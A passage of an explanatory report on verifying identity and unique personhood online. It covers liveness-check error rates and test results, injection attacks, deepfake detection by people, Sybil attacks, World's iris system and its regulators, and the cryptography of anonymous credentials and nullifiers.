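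Voice checks usually rely on the same defence, asking the customer to say a new sentence. A recording of the customer's voice fails this test, but a program that clones the voice can read any sentence aloud. The system must then also judge whether the sound came from a living speaker, as a passive check does. The same applies to faces when software can generate one fast enough to follow instructions.

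Special hardware can add cues. Apple's face-recognition camera, for example, measures depth and takes 2D and depth images in a random order. A bank that accepts ordinary webcams doesn't get these cues.

### The two standard error rates

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines how testers measure this step. The attack presentation classification error rate, or APCER, is the share of attacks that the system classifies as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate, or BPCER, is the share of genuine presentations that it classifies as attacks. These are the false accept and false reject rates of the liveness decision alone, so a thief who shows their own living face beside a stolen passport does not count as an attack in either.

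For example, a laboratory might test a system with 300 printed photos, 300 screens and 300 masks, and find that it accepts 3 photos, 6 screens and 45 masks. The APCER is 1% for photos, 2% for screens and 15% for masks. The 6% average is misleading because an attacker who knows about the masks will use one. If the system also refuses 30 of 1,000 genuine users, its BPCER is 3%. A stricter threshold might cut the masks accepted to 15, an APCER of 5%, but raise the genuine users refused to 80, a BPCER of 8%.

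Neither rate accounts for repeated attempts. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) points out that remote attackers work in private, where they can easily try again. At an APCER of 15%, five independent attempts have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once, so limiting retries can matter as much as improving the algorithm.

### What independent tests found

Ngan and colleagues tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack attempts and 21,000 genuine images. They allowed each algorithm to refuse 1% of genuine images and then counted the attacks it missed. In attempts to impersonate somebody, the best algorithms caught every ordinary printed photo and screen, and one caught every flexible silicone mask. On one type of attack, which NIST has not named, the best algorithm missed 13%. Even the most suitable algorithm had to refuse 20% of genuine images to miss only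 1% of attacks of that type.

The NIST researchers also tested evasion, in which people try not to be recognised as themselves, for instance to enrol again under another name. The unnamed attack was even harder to detect in this test, with the best algorithm missing 62% of attempts at the same 1% setting. This is a problem for any bank that does search its existing customers. But these results are from 2023, and in his slides NIST's Grother planned a new round with new data for late 2025.

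NIST used stored pictures, while DHS also recruited people for its 2024 test. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that 661 volunteers used six active systems, and that 15 passive systems judged images the testers had collected earlier. DHS wanted systems to refuse fewer than 3% of genuine users, but the active systems refused between 3.5% and 58.6%. Security results were better, with two active and two passive systems stopping every attack. However, Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that the weakest system missed 88% of screens and printouts, compared with a median of 2%.

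DHS results released in March 2026 show a different pattern, at least for passive systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of twelve passive systems met the minimum standard for genuine users, but only one met it for attacks. That system, from Paravision, refused fewer than 0.5% of genuine users, missed 1.7% of attacks and took 2.3 seconds. An active system from Idemia refused 4.8% of genuine users, missed 3.3% of attacks and took 23 seconds. Another active system caught every attack and refused about 6% of genuine users. Paravision's product chief said that passive checks are no longer the weaker option, but among the twelve passive systems tested, that holds only for Paravision's own.

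Lighting can matter more than the choice between active and passive checks. For *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) photographed 634 volunteers with three phone models and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive systems. The makers had set their systems to refuse about 1% of genuine users. In office light, with a staff member guiding each volunteer, seven of the nine refused fewer than 3% of genuine users on all three phones. When volunteers used an app that took the picture automatically, four systems stayed below 3%. In near darkness, with staff help again, only one did. The table shows five of the systems, each on the phone where it refused the most genuine users.

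| System | Office light, staff help | Automatic capture | Low light, staff help |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| D | 0% | 21% | 7% |
| F | 5% | 39% | 50% |
| B | 44% | 24% | 31% |

System C would look perfect to a buyer who tested it only in an office. In the dark, it refused real people 4% of the time on a Samsung phone and 66% of the time on an iPhone. The study included no attacks, so it doesn't show whether system G detects them well or is merely lenient.

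### Who gets turned away

Age made the clearest difference in the 2024 DHS test. Active systems wrongly refused 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of people aged 46 and over. The gap appeared in 10 of the 12 combinations of system and phone type, while differences by gender, race and skin tone were not consistent. In an active check, people have to follow instructions on a small screen within a time limit, so some of the gap may come from the instructions rather than the face analysis. The published summaries do not separate the two causes.

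The studies disagree on race and skin tone, partly because they measured different things. Ngan and colleagues saw no obvious trend across 82 liveness algorithms. Fatima and colleagues tested whole products and found that one refused Black participants and people with darker skin more often than chance would explain. Another refused Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often than its average. For two products, no group's refusal rate was outside the margin of error. That margin was between 4 and 8 percentage points, so the study could have missed smaller differences.

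A bank has to test the product it buys, on the phones its customers own, rather than rely on general findings. An average over all customers can hide a group that the check regularly shuts out.

### Attacks that go around the camera

All these tests put a fake in front of a genuine camera. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and replaces the data it should have supplied, so the picture has no screen edge, paper grain or reflection for the software to find. The tests don't measure this attack, so a system could catch every photo and mask in a laboratory, score an APCER of zero, and still accept injected video.

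Better liveness checks can encourage injection. In Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta of the testing company CLR Labs explains that good systems easily recognise a screen held up to the camera, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera. An attacker who has found a way to inject data can also repeat the attack in bulk, whereas a person has to hold up each mask, as experts from the European Association for Biometrics warn in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*.

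Standards have been slow to catch up. ISO/IEC 30107-1 lists nine points where someone could attack a biometric system, but the 30107 series covers only the first, the presentation to the sensor. The European standards body CEN addressed the second, the data flow behind the sensor, in *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024). It separates defences against the method of injection from defences against the fake material, and sets out how a laboratory should test and rate both. The specification is provisional, with an initial life of three years. CEN's members are due to comment in late 2026, after two years, on whether it should become a full European standard.

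The international version, ISO/IEC 25456, is at an earlier stage. ISO's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* listed it in June 2026 as a working draft whose comment period had closed. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned year for the ISO standard. The American laboratory iBeta began testing products against the European specification in June 2026. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, already requires injection tests in its own standard for remote identity checks, ETSI 119 461. A buyer cannot tell from an ISO/IEC 30107 certificate alone whether a product detects injection attacks.

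Device attestation could help by showing that approved hardware and software took the picture. An attacker would then have to go back to holding a fake in front of the lens, where liveness checks are strongest. The European experts consider attestation inside the camera possible but unlikely to become compulsory soon, and many webcams lack it. Without it, the bank has to recognise the fake by its content, so the limit on judging by output alone applies.

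Detectors of synthetic media have done much worse on material from the internet than on the collections researchers built for testing. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Nuria Chandra and colleagues (2025) gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024. Compared with older benchmarks, the area under the ROC curve for leading open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Commercial detectors did better but did not match expert forensic analysts. A bank's task may be easier, because a selfie taken to its instructions is less messy than a social media clip. But the bank faces attackers who can test a fake against the check before using it in a real attack.

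### People as judges of faces and voices

When the software is unsure, a person often makes the final decision. In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 papers covering 86,155 participants and found an overall accuracy of 55.5%, not reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing. People were right about 53% of the time on images, 57% on video and 62% on audio. Training, feedback or help from AI raised the average to about 65%. Much of the material in these studies is older than today's generators, so the figures probably overstate how well people detect deepfakes now.

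Voices are no safer. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid (2025) played listeners real voices and AI clones of the same speakers. Listeners thought a clone and the real voice were the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time.

A reviewer this weak can undo much of the protection a good liveness check provides. Suppose a bank uses a check that misses 3.3% of attacks, as Idemia's did. To avoid turning away genuine customers, it sends every refusal to a reviewer who looks only at the picture and accepts 45% of fakes. Of 100 attackers, about 3 get past the software, and the reviewer accepts about 44 of the other 97. The false accept rate rises from about 3% to 47%. A human fallback makes sense only if the reviewer can use a check the software lacked, such as a call to the customer's known number or a visit to a branch.

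The engineering company Arup lost about US$25 million in 2024 because an employee had only the picture and sound of a video call to judge who was on it. The employee, in the Hong Kong office, had received a message that appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain and asked for a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud at first, but made 15 transfers to five bank accounts after the call, in which the chief financial officer and several colleagues seemed to be present. Hong Kong police said that everyone else on the call was fake.

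Police said the criminals had prepared the video in advance from public footage, and that the figures on screen did not really interact with the employee. By that account, the case does not prove that deepfakes can hold a live conversation, although news coverage often treats it as proof. An unexpected question might have exposed the fraud, much as an active liveness check exposes a recording, though software that answers in real time would weaken that defence. The employee discovered the fraud only after contacting head office. Calling head office before the first transfer, on a number the company already had, would have tested the request without relying on anyone to spot a fake face.

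## Establishing that someone is one unique person

The organiser of an online vote may not need to know voters' names, but must ensure that nobody votes twice. A liveness check only confirms that a living person is present, so the same person could pass it each time they enrolled. The organiser must either keep some information about everyone who has enrolled and compare each newcomer with it, or design enrolment so that nobody can complete it twice.

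### The Sybil attack

In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many independent participants. The name comes from a 1973 book about a woman with multiple personalities. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) studied the problem in peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers store copies of each other's files. Copying a file to five apparently separate machines doesn't protect it if they are all the same machine.

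In Douceur's model, a computer has no information about the others except their messages. Without a trusted agency to vouch for newcomers, it has to rely on its own tests or on other participants. A test can show that two identities belong to different machines only if one machine could not do the work of both. For example, the computer could send every newcomer a hard calculation with a deadline. An attacker with 50 times the power of the weakest machine the system admits can then pass as 50 newcomers. If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can pass as any number of newcomers, because the same machine can finish one test and then take the next under another name.

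Vouching does not establish that a newcomer is one unique person. If a newcomer needs three members to vouch for it, three dishonest members can vouch for as many invented newcomers as they like. Even one attacker with an ordinary machine can exploit honest members who run their tests at different times. In a network with 900 honest members, the attacker can show a different name to each group of three and collect enough vouchers for 300 identities.

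Douceur concludes that, without a trusted authority, a system can rely on identities being distinct only under three conditions. All participants must have nearly equal resources, everyone must test all identities at the same moment, and the number of participants required to vouch for an identity must exceed the number of dishonest or faulty participants in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for any large network.

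The proof is about computers rather than people. A rich attacker can buy more processors but not a second body, and a body can be in only one place at a time. Douceur notes that methods for establishing people's identities online generally depend on some direct contact in the physical world.

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that an appointed authority must still ensure that each participant receives exactly one identity, and that Douceur offers no method for doing so.

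### The case for personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) proposes a digital credential that shows its holder is a person without revealing who they are. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential. The holder has a different pseudonym at each website, and the websites and the issuer cannot link these pseudonyms, even by working together.

Their argument depends on AI being unable to pass convincingly as a person offline or to break the best cryptography. Software can't obtain a credential if issuers require offline evidence, and it can't forge one if the cryptography is sound.

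The offline half is most convincing when applicants have to appear in person, because a language model can't. But Adler and colleagues also accept a passport instead of a visit at enrolment, as evidence that its holder completed the necessary in-person steps earlier. This is reasonable in principle, but its reliability depends largely on how the credential issuer checks the passport.

A clerk at a counter can handle the passport and look at the applicant. If the applicant is remote, they can use a phone to read the chip that many passports contain. The issuing state has signed the data on the chip, and AI cannot forge that signature. But a stolen passport also carries a valid signature, so whoever checks the passport still has to establish that the rightful holder is present.

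If the applicant sends only a selfie and a photo of the passport, the earlier visit to a passport office doesn't protect the issuer, because the issuer can't tell whether the passport exists. Adler and colleagues accept that AI can fake such pictures, and add that criminals can buy photos of real people holding their passports. An issuer that enrols people this way can't rely on the offline part of the argument.

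Even when people must enrol in person, an attacker can pay others to enrol and hand over their credentials. A dishonest issuer can also create credentials for people who do not exist, and cryptography cannot prevent this because the issuer's signature is genuine. Adler and colleagues list fraud by issuers among the risks and suggest outside audits. Enrolment in person therefore keeps AI out only if the issuer's staff are honest and careful.

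The root of trust is the evidence an issuer relies on when it enrols someone. It can be a government document, a biometric, vouching by acquaintances, or attendance at an event that everyone else attends at the same time.

### Government documents

An issuer that relies on passports or identity cards depends mostly on the state, which already tries to give each person only one. The app ZKPassport, for example, reads a passport's chip and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the holder has a valid passport, without revealing the name on it. Adler and colleagues explain that an issuer can record that an ID number has been used without recording which credential it issued. It can then refuse a second application with the same number without being able to trace the first credential.

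The main weakness is that people and documents do not match one to one. Someone with two nationalities can hold two passports, and a renewed passport often has a new number. The issuer could compare names and dates of birth instead, but two people can share both, and two countries may spell one person's name differently. Most people could use these errors to get a few extra credentials at most. A government can do far more damage because it can print any number of genuine passports for people who do not exist.

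Requiring documents also excludes many people. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people have no official identification, and warn that refugees may struggle to obtain or keep a credential based on such identification. A hostile government could also refuse documents to its critics, who may benefit most from speaking anonymously online.

### Iris scans and the arithmetic of uniqueness

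Nearly everyone has a face, fingerprints and irises, even people without identity documents. World, a project that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded as Worldcoin, uses the iris. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes how a sphere called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they are a unique human, after which World issues them a World ID. The company Tools for Humanity builds the system.

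Software turns the fine texture of each iris into an iris code, a long string of ones and zeros. Two pictures of the same eye never give exactly the same code, because light, angle and eyelids vary, so the software calculates the share of digits that differ. This share is usually close to half for two different eyes and much lower for two pictures of the same eye. If it falls below a threshold, the software treats the codes as a match and refuses the newcomer as already enrolled.

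A false match in this search turns away a genuine newcomer, and a missed match lets somebody enrol twice. The software compares each newcomer with all *N* stored codes, so the expected number of false matches is *N* times the false match rate, *f*. One is enough for a refusal, and the chance of at least one is:

*1 − (1 − f)ᴺ*

If the false match rate is one in a billion and the system stores 18 million codes, a newcomer gets 0.018 false matches on average, so the system wrongly blocks about 1.8% of newcomers. With a billion codes, the average is 1, but the system blocks about 63% of newcomers because some match several codes and others match none. The table also shows the results for a rate of one in a trillion.

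| Stored codes | Newcomers blocked at one in a billion | Newcomers blocked at one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 18 million | 1.8% | 0.002% |
| 1 billion | 63% | 0.1% |
| 8 billion | more than 99.9% | 0.8% |

World's white paper reports a false match rate of about one in a trillion, at a setting that still recognises more than 99% of people who return. At that rate, the system would wrongly refuse about 500,000 people by the time it reached a billion users. That is a small share, but each would need a way to appeal.

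World uses both eyes to counter the growth in errors. If each eye produces a false match once in a million comparisons, and the errors are independent, both will falsely match only once in a trillion. But if the system refuses people only when both eyes match, someone who wants a second World ID needs to spoil the picture of only one eye. Even without tampering, if the software fails to recognise 1% of returning eyes, it will miss at least one of a returning person's two eyes about 2% of the time and let that person enrol again.

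Outsiders will find World's figure hard to confirm. Observing an error that happens once in a trillion comparisons takes at least a trillion comparisons. World has enough data, since about 1.4 million enrolled people provide that many pairs. But two matching stored codes may come from two people or from one person who enrolled twice, and it's hard to tell which when the system keeps no names.

India's Aadhaar identity system shows that a search on this scale is feasible. It has enrolled more than a billion people, using fingerprints and faces as well as irises. But unlike World, Aadhaar keeps names and addresses, which help staff settle doubtful cases.

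### How large World is

World is still far from the scale at which its error rate would matter most. The Orb had verified almost 18 million people by April 2026, less than 2% of the company's goal of one billion, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026), which draws on Business Insider. In June, Tools for Humanity began laying off staff. In July, the World Foundation raised $52 million by selling its digital currency, WLD, according to Dina's *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (2026).

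In October 2026, World ID became available to Zoom's business customers. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) names Bain Capital and VanEck Funds among the firms adopting it. These adoptions are weaker evidence of demand than they seem. Torpey points out that two of the first partners, or their affiliates, had bought WLD, and cites a report that no bank had signed up by name.

The Zoom product also does not depend on uniqueness. It compares the face picture from the Orb, a new selfie and frames from the video call, and shows a badge if all three match. That could help against a fraud like the one at Arup, because a fake finance chief would have no matching Orb picture. The check would work just as well if the real finance chief had two World IDs. The badge lasts 24 hours by default, and employers can extend it to 30 days, so it does not prove that the same person is on every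 call in that period.

An online vote does need each voter to be a unique person, so it matters who World can verify. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that World's proof that somebody is human still requires a visit to an Orb. That leaves out people who live far from one, people whose eyes the Orb cannot read, people who do not want a company to scan them, and people in places where the authorities have stopped the scanning.

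### World and the data-protection authorities

To detect duplicates, the system must keep some data about everyone who enrolled earlier. Most of World's legal trouble concerns what data it keeps and how it obtained consent. The table lists the main decisions since 2024.

| Place | Date | Decision | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | May 2024 | Stop scanning | Collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive" |
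| Bavaria | December 2024 | Erase iris codes | Breaches of EU data law, including storage of codes as plain text |
| Kenya | May 2025 | Delete biometric data | World had induced consent by offering WLD |
| Philippines | October 2025 | Cease and desist | Payment in tokens made consent invalid |
| Colombia | October 2025 | Close all data processing and delete iris codes | Paid consent, unclear purposes, inadequate security |
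| Spain | February 2026 | Warning before a planned relaunch | Processing might breach EU data law |

Torpey describes the decisions in Hong Kong, Kenya and the Philippines, and also names Spain, Portugal and Indonesia among the places where authorities have acted. In March 2024, Spain blocked the project and Portugal ordered it to stop collecting data. Indonesia suspended it in May 2025. Adler and colleagues noted in 2024 that some governments had already lifted their restrictions.

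Moss (2026), in *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin's Iris-Scanning Operation*, reports that on 18 June 2026 Colombia's regulator rejected the companies' appeals against its shutdown order, leaving them no further recourse. Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures* reports that the first order came less than two months after World opened its largest shop yet, in Bogotá.

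The Bavarian data-protection authority leads on World in the EU because the project has its European headquarters in Bavaria. It began investigating in spring 2023, according to its press release, BayLDA (2024). In a decision published by Europe's data-protection board, EDPB (2025), the authority reprimanded the Worldcoin Foundation for keeping iris codes as plain text from July 2023 to May 2024. It also ordered the foundation to erase the European codes within a week of the decision becoming final. World appealed the decision.

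In Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR says German regulator*, Damien Kieran, then World's chief privacy officer, says the decision concerns processes the company no longer uses. World now splits each code into three pieces and stores them separately. For example, to hide the number 7, a system can store 52, 81 and 74 in three places. Each number looks random, but they add up to 207, and the last two digits give back the 7. The holders of the pieces can use multi-party computation to compare a newcomer's code with the stored ones without putting any code back together.

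Splitting the data across databases is an improvement, because a thief who breaks into one learns nothing. World also argues that the data are anonymous once they leave the Orb. Colombia's regulator accepts encryption and splitting as legitimate safeguards, but says they do not make data anonymous if the system can still single out an individual. The regulator has the better argument, because the purpose of the search is to recognise a person who comes back.

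Spain's authority takes a similar view of the iris code. AEPD (2026) says that World may be processing biometric data, and that its risk assessment must consider whether an alternative without biometrics would work as well. The authority also doubts that users fully control the data on their phones, because they can access it only through the company's app. It adds that checking a person against their own record, on their own device, can be less intrusive than identifying them among many. World could do the Zoom check that way, but not the search for duplicates. In this precautionary warning, the authority does not find that World broke the law. World nevertheless postponed its Spanish relaunch, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

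The objection to payment is easier to address. World told the Spanish authority that it would replace tokens in Spain with benefits such as digital subscriptions. A smaller reward would also weaken the motive to enrol twice or recruit others. But the tokens helped to attract users, and websites have little use for a credential that few people hold.

Deletion is harder to reconcile with uniqueness. Once World erases somebody's code, it can't recognise that person at the next scan. It can cancel the old World ID at the same time, so that the person never holds two. But if the person later gets a new one, a website that banned the old credential can't link the two.

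### Vouching by acquaintances

A system based on vouching needs no passports or special cameras. In BrightID, users connect with people they know by scanning a code on each other's phones, and software analyses the network of connections. An attacker can create a thousand accounts and connect them to each other, but connecting them to genuine users means persuading those users one by one. The fake accounts therefore tend to form a dense cluster with few links to everyone else. The software can start from a few trusted accounts and rate other accounts as less likely to be genuine if only a few links connect their cluster to the trusted ones.

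To join Proof of Humanity, a register launched in 2021, an applicant publishes a photo and a short video, pays a deposit and finds a registered member to vouch for them. Anyone can then challenge the application, for instance because the same face already appears in the register. A jury decides the dispute, and a successful challenger receives a reward.

Vouching is better evidence that someone exists than that they have enrolled only once. Adler and colleagues point out that a person may collect several credentials from separate social circles. A woman could enrol once through her colleagues and again through her tennis club, and everyone who vouched for her would be honest in saying they know her. People who vouch dishonestly do more harm, as Douceur's result predicts. Analysing the map limits how many fakes an attacker can attach to each link with a genuine user, but doesn't reduce the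 number to zero.

AI makes those links easier to form. If users accept contacts they know only from text chats, a language model can build thousands of friendships at once, and interrogators in the Turing tests often mistook such models for people. Connecting only in person prevents this. Proof of Humanity's videos have a similar weakness, because a video generator can supply a new face for every application and the challengers will find no duplicate.

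Vouching shuts out people who know no members, such as recent migrants and people who live in isolation. A public register of faces also deters anyone who needs to stay anonymous. Adler and colleagues suggest adding biometrics to a vouching system to catch duplicates, but they concede that this may defeat the reason for choosing vouching.

### Events that everyone attends at once

In 2008, the computer scientists Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed "pseudonym parties", which rely on the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. People gather at many sites on the same day. At a fixed moment the organisers close the entrances, and everyone inside receives one token on the way out. The organisers don't need to collect names, photos or scans, or keep a record of who came.

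This comes close to meeting two of Douceur's conditions, because everybody has the same resource, one body, and takes the test at the same time. The remaining danger is that the organisers of a site invent people who never came. Encointer, a system for local digital currencies with a community in Zurich, reduces this risk by assigning participants at random to small groups, which meet simultaneously and confirm who is present. If a tenth of all participants are conspirators, a random group of five will consist entirely of conspirators once in 100,000 times. If half are, this happens about 3% of the time.

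Such a system takes up everybody's time. Tokens have to expire, or people would accumulate them by collecting a new one at every event, so participants must keep attending. Anyone who is ill, caring for a child, working at the time or living far from a site misses out on a token. A worldwide system would also have to hold its events at the same moment everywhere, which would always be the middle of the night for some people.

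Idena, launched in 2019, moved the event online. Participants all over the world take a short test at the same moment. They see the same few pictures in two orders and choose the order that tells a sensible story. The time limit is meant to keep one person from taking the test for several accounts.

Idena's simultaneous tests work only while the puzzles require a person. In Douceur's terms, an attacker can hold as many identities as tests they can take at once. A person can manage one or two, but a program that can solve the picture puzzles can take as many at once as its operator can pay for. Idena therefore has the same weakness as a CAPTCHA, whereas a physical gathering does not depend on what software can solve.

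### Several issuers instead of one

A single worldwide issuer could enforce the strictest limit on credentials per person, because it could compare every newcomer with everyone already enrolled. Adler and colleagues still oppose the idea. People who distrusted the issuer or its method would have to enroll anyway or go without a credential. Someone who lost their credential could not get another from a different issuer. The issuer might also be able to choose which websites could use the system.

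Adler and colleagues also reject issuers that set no limit on how many credentials a person can get. Such issuers would need little personal data and have little power, but an attacker could collect any number of credentials. The researchers prefer several issuers, each giving a person at most one credential. Someone who objects to iris scans could then use a passport, and someone without a passport could ask acquaintances to vouch for them.

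Their design gives up some protection against Sybil attacks. If a website accepts three issuers, one person can open three accounts. If a quarter of the participants in an online vote use all three credentials and the rest use one each, that quarter casts half the votes. This is acceptable on a discussion forum, because a spammer with three accounts is much less trouble than one with a thousand and runs out after three bans. But three accounts per person is too many for a close vote or a scheme that pays everyone the same amount.

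The limit of three also assumes that every issuer is equally careful. If one of them lets a person collect 100 credentials, that person can open 102 accounts, even if the other two issue only one credential each. A website that accepts several issuers therefore has to judge each of them, and dropping a careless one locks out the real people who enrolled there.

Adler and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the overlap. A website could choose issuers that serve different groups, such as residents of different states, so that few people qualify for more than one. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check privately whether somebody has already used it with another issuer. But this check requires issuers to cooperate, and some people will have chosen one issuer to avoid dealing with another. The check also does not work across different roots of trust, because an issuer cannot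 use a passport to identify the same person's iris code.

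## Proving personhood to a website without giving a name

After enrolling, a voter still has to prove to the voting website that an issuer accepted them. Showing a passport or a numbered card would prove this, but every website would then see the same name or number and could use it to combine records with other websites.

In the 1980s the cryptographer David Chaum proposed anonymous credentials. The issuer may know who the holder is, but a website learns only that the visitor has a valid credential, even if the website and the issuer share their records. Chaum built these credentials from blind signatures, the method behind Privacy Pass tokens.

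Each of these tokens must work only once, or a holder could give copies of one to many bots. A website also can't tell whether two tokens came from the same person, so tokens alone don't stop someone from registering twice. Later designs let the holder keep a single credential and make a new zero-knowledge proof from it at each visit.

### How a proof can reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything more. In 1989, Claus Schnorr published a way to do this. Suppose Ana's secret is 7, and all calculations keep only the remainder after division by 23. Her public value is 13, the remainder of 2⁷, or 128. She wants to prove she knows which power of 2 leaves 13.

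Ana picks a random number, say 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16. The website replies with a random challenge, say 3. Ana adds 3 times her secret, 7, to her random number and gets 25. When divided by 23, powers of 2 leave remainders that repeat every 11 steps, so she subtracts 22 and sends 3. The website uses her public key, 13, to check that 2³ and 16 × 13³ leave the same remainder, which is 8 here.

A cheat who correctly guesses the challenge in advance can prepare a matching pair of messages. This example has only 11 possible challenges, but a real system has far too many to guess. The website learns nothing about the secret because Ana's random number masks it. The website could have written a valid-looking exchange itself by choosing the challenge and the answer first.

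With numbers this small, anyone can find the 7 by trial and error. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to calculate the secret from the public value. That calculation is called the discrete logarithm problem, and much of today's cryptography depends on its difficulty.

### One credential at a forum and a shop

In a personhood system, Ana's phone creates a long random secret and runs it through a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking output that nobody can feasibly reverse. The issuer, which never sees the secret, checks that Ana hasn't already enrolled and adds this output, called a commitment, to a public list.

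When Ana visits a forum, her phone proves that it holds the secret behind one of the entries on the list, without revealing which one. To keep the proof short, the system hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value is left. The phone then only has to prove that a chain of hashes leads from its entry to that value. For a list of a billion people, the chain has 30 steps.

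This proof alone would let Ana open a new account every day. Her phone therefore also sends a nullifier, a tag that exposes a second use of the same credential:

*tag = hash(secret, service name)*

The proof covers the tag too, so Ana can't make one up. The tags in this table are invented.

| Visit | Calculation | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| Forum, Monday | hash(secret, "forum") | 7c41… |
| Forum, Friday | hash(secret, "forum") | 7c41… |
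| Shop, Friday | hash(secret, "shop") | e90a… |

When the same person returns, the forum gets the same tag, so it can refuse a second account or enforce a ban. The forum and the shop can't tell that their tags belong to the same person unless they guess the secret, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values if it is 256 bits long. The issuer can't help them, because it holds only the commitment.

The secret has to be something nobody else knows. *Privacy preserving nullifiers for proof of identity applications* discusses a shortcut for passports, which is to hash the government's signature on the chip. This prevents reuse, but a government that keeps copies of its signatures could calculate the same tags and find out who used a service.

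World now derives a narrower tag from the user, the service and the action, as shown in *world_id_primitives*, part of World ID's published code. Each tag works once, so a forum would ask Ana for one when she registers and use an ordinary login after that.

None of this hides what Ana reveals in other ways. The shop needs a delivery address, and both websites may see the same internet address or recognise her browser.

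### If the secret leaks

A thief who copies Ana's secret can pose as her. The thief can also calculate her tag for every service and look for it in any records that a website leaks or publishes. Replacing the secret stops the impersonation but doesn't hide her past activity, because the old tags remain on file.

One remedy is to make the tag depend on a second secret, a key split among a committee of independent computers so that no single party holds it. Ana's phone needs several of these computers to help calculate each tag. The phone disguises its request with a random number, much as in Privacy Pass, so the computers can't read what they are processing. TACEO, which sells this service, says in *Distributed Nullifiers* that World and zkPassport use it in production.

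A stolen secret alone is then not enough to rebuild old tags offline. The thief could still ask the committee for them, so the design Ethereum IPTF describes limits requests to the committee. But if enough committee members collude, they can rebuild the shared key and remove the extra protection. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports that World's new version also lets users replace keys.

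### What a formal proof covers

In *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) aim to define what a proof-of-personhood system should guarantee. They describe an ideal functionality, an imaginary intermediary that always behaves correctly, and give constructions meant to achieve the same guarantees without such an intermediary. These guarantees include Sybil resistance, which means that one person cannot pass as several in the same setting. Authenticated personhood ties an accepted proof to a credential from a trusted issuer, and unlinkability means that nobody can connect a person's activity in different settings.

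Their framework combines personhood credentials with "verifiable relationship credentials", which people issue to each other as evidence of reputation and real-world contact. For example, a neighbourhood forum might ask Ana to prove that three other credential holders know her, without naming them. This could help against an issuer that invents people, since they would have no real acquaintances. As with other vouching systems, though, relationship credentials don't show that each person has only one personhood credential. That still depends on the issuer, which the framework assumes is trustworthy.

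### Whether AI can break the cryptography

Adler and colleagues' case for personhood credentials assumes that AI cannot break the best cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) gives reason to examine that assumption. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found better attacks on several schemes, and the two main results cost about $100,000 each in computing. The table compares the public results with the cryptography World ID uses.

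| Scheme | AI-assisted result | Role in World ID proofs |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK, a proposed signature scheme | Attack on the smallest keys cut from about 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps | None; not deployed anywhere |
| AES, a widely used cipher | Attack on 7 of its 10 rounds made 200 to 800 times faster, still impractical | None |
| Poseidon, a hash function | Attacks improved less than tenfold | Uses the successor, Poseidon2 |
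| Elliptic curves and pairings | No attack published | Proofs and signatures depend on them |

Poseidon matters most for privacy, because anyone who could reverse the hash could recover secrets from stored tags. Ivezic (2026), in *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash*, reports that nobody has published a practical break of the full function at recommended settings. Poseidon2 has a less reassuring record. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, said in February that researchers had found problems that might require extra rounds or a return to the original Poseidon.

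Elliptic curves are the greater worry. They are sets of points that support arithmetic like Ana's powers of 2, and a pairing is a function that combines two such points. Worldcoin's library for making World ID proofs, *world-id-proof*, relies on a pairing-based proof system called Groth16 and on two curves of roughly 256 bits.

In October 2026 Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation warned that AI might break elliptic-curve signatures within months. 胡 (2026) reports in *擅长数学的AI能破解密码算法？* that Yehuda Lindell, head of cryptography at the exchange Coinbase, called it irresponsible to say so without evidence. On 2 December, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not say that any algorithm was broken. Zvi Mowshowitz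 writes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026) that the warnings followed unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic.

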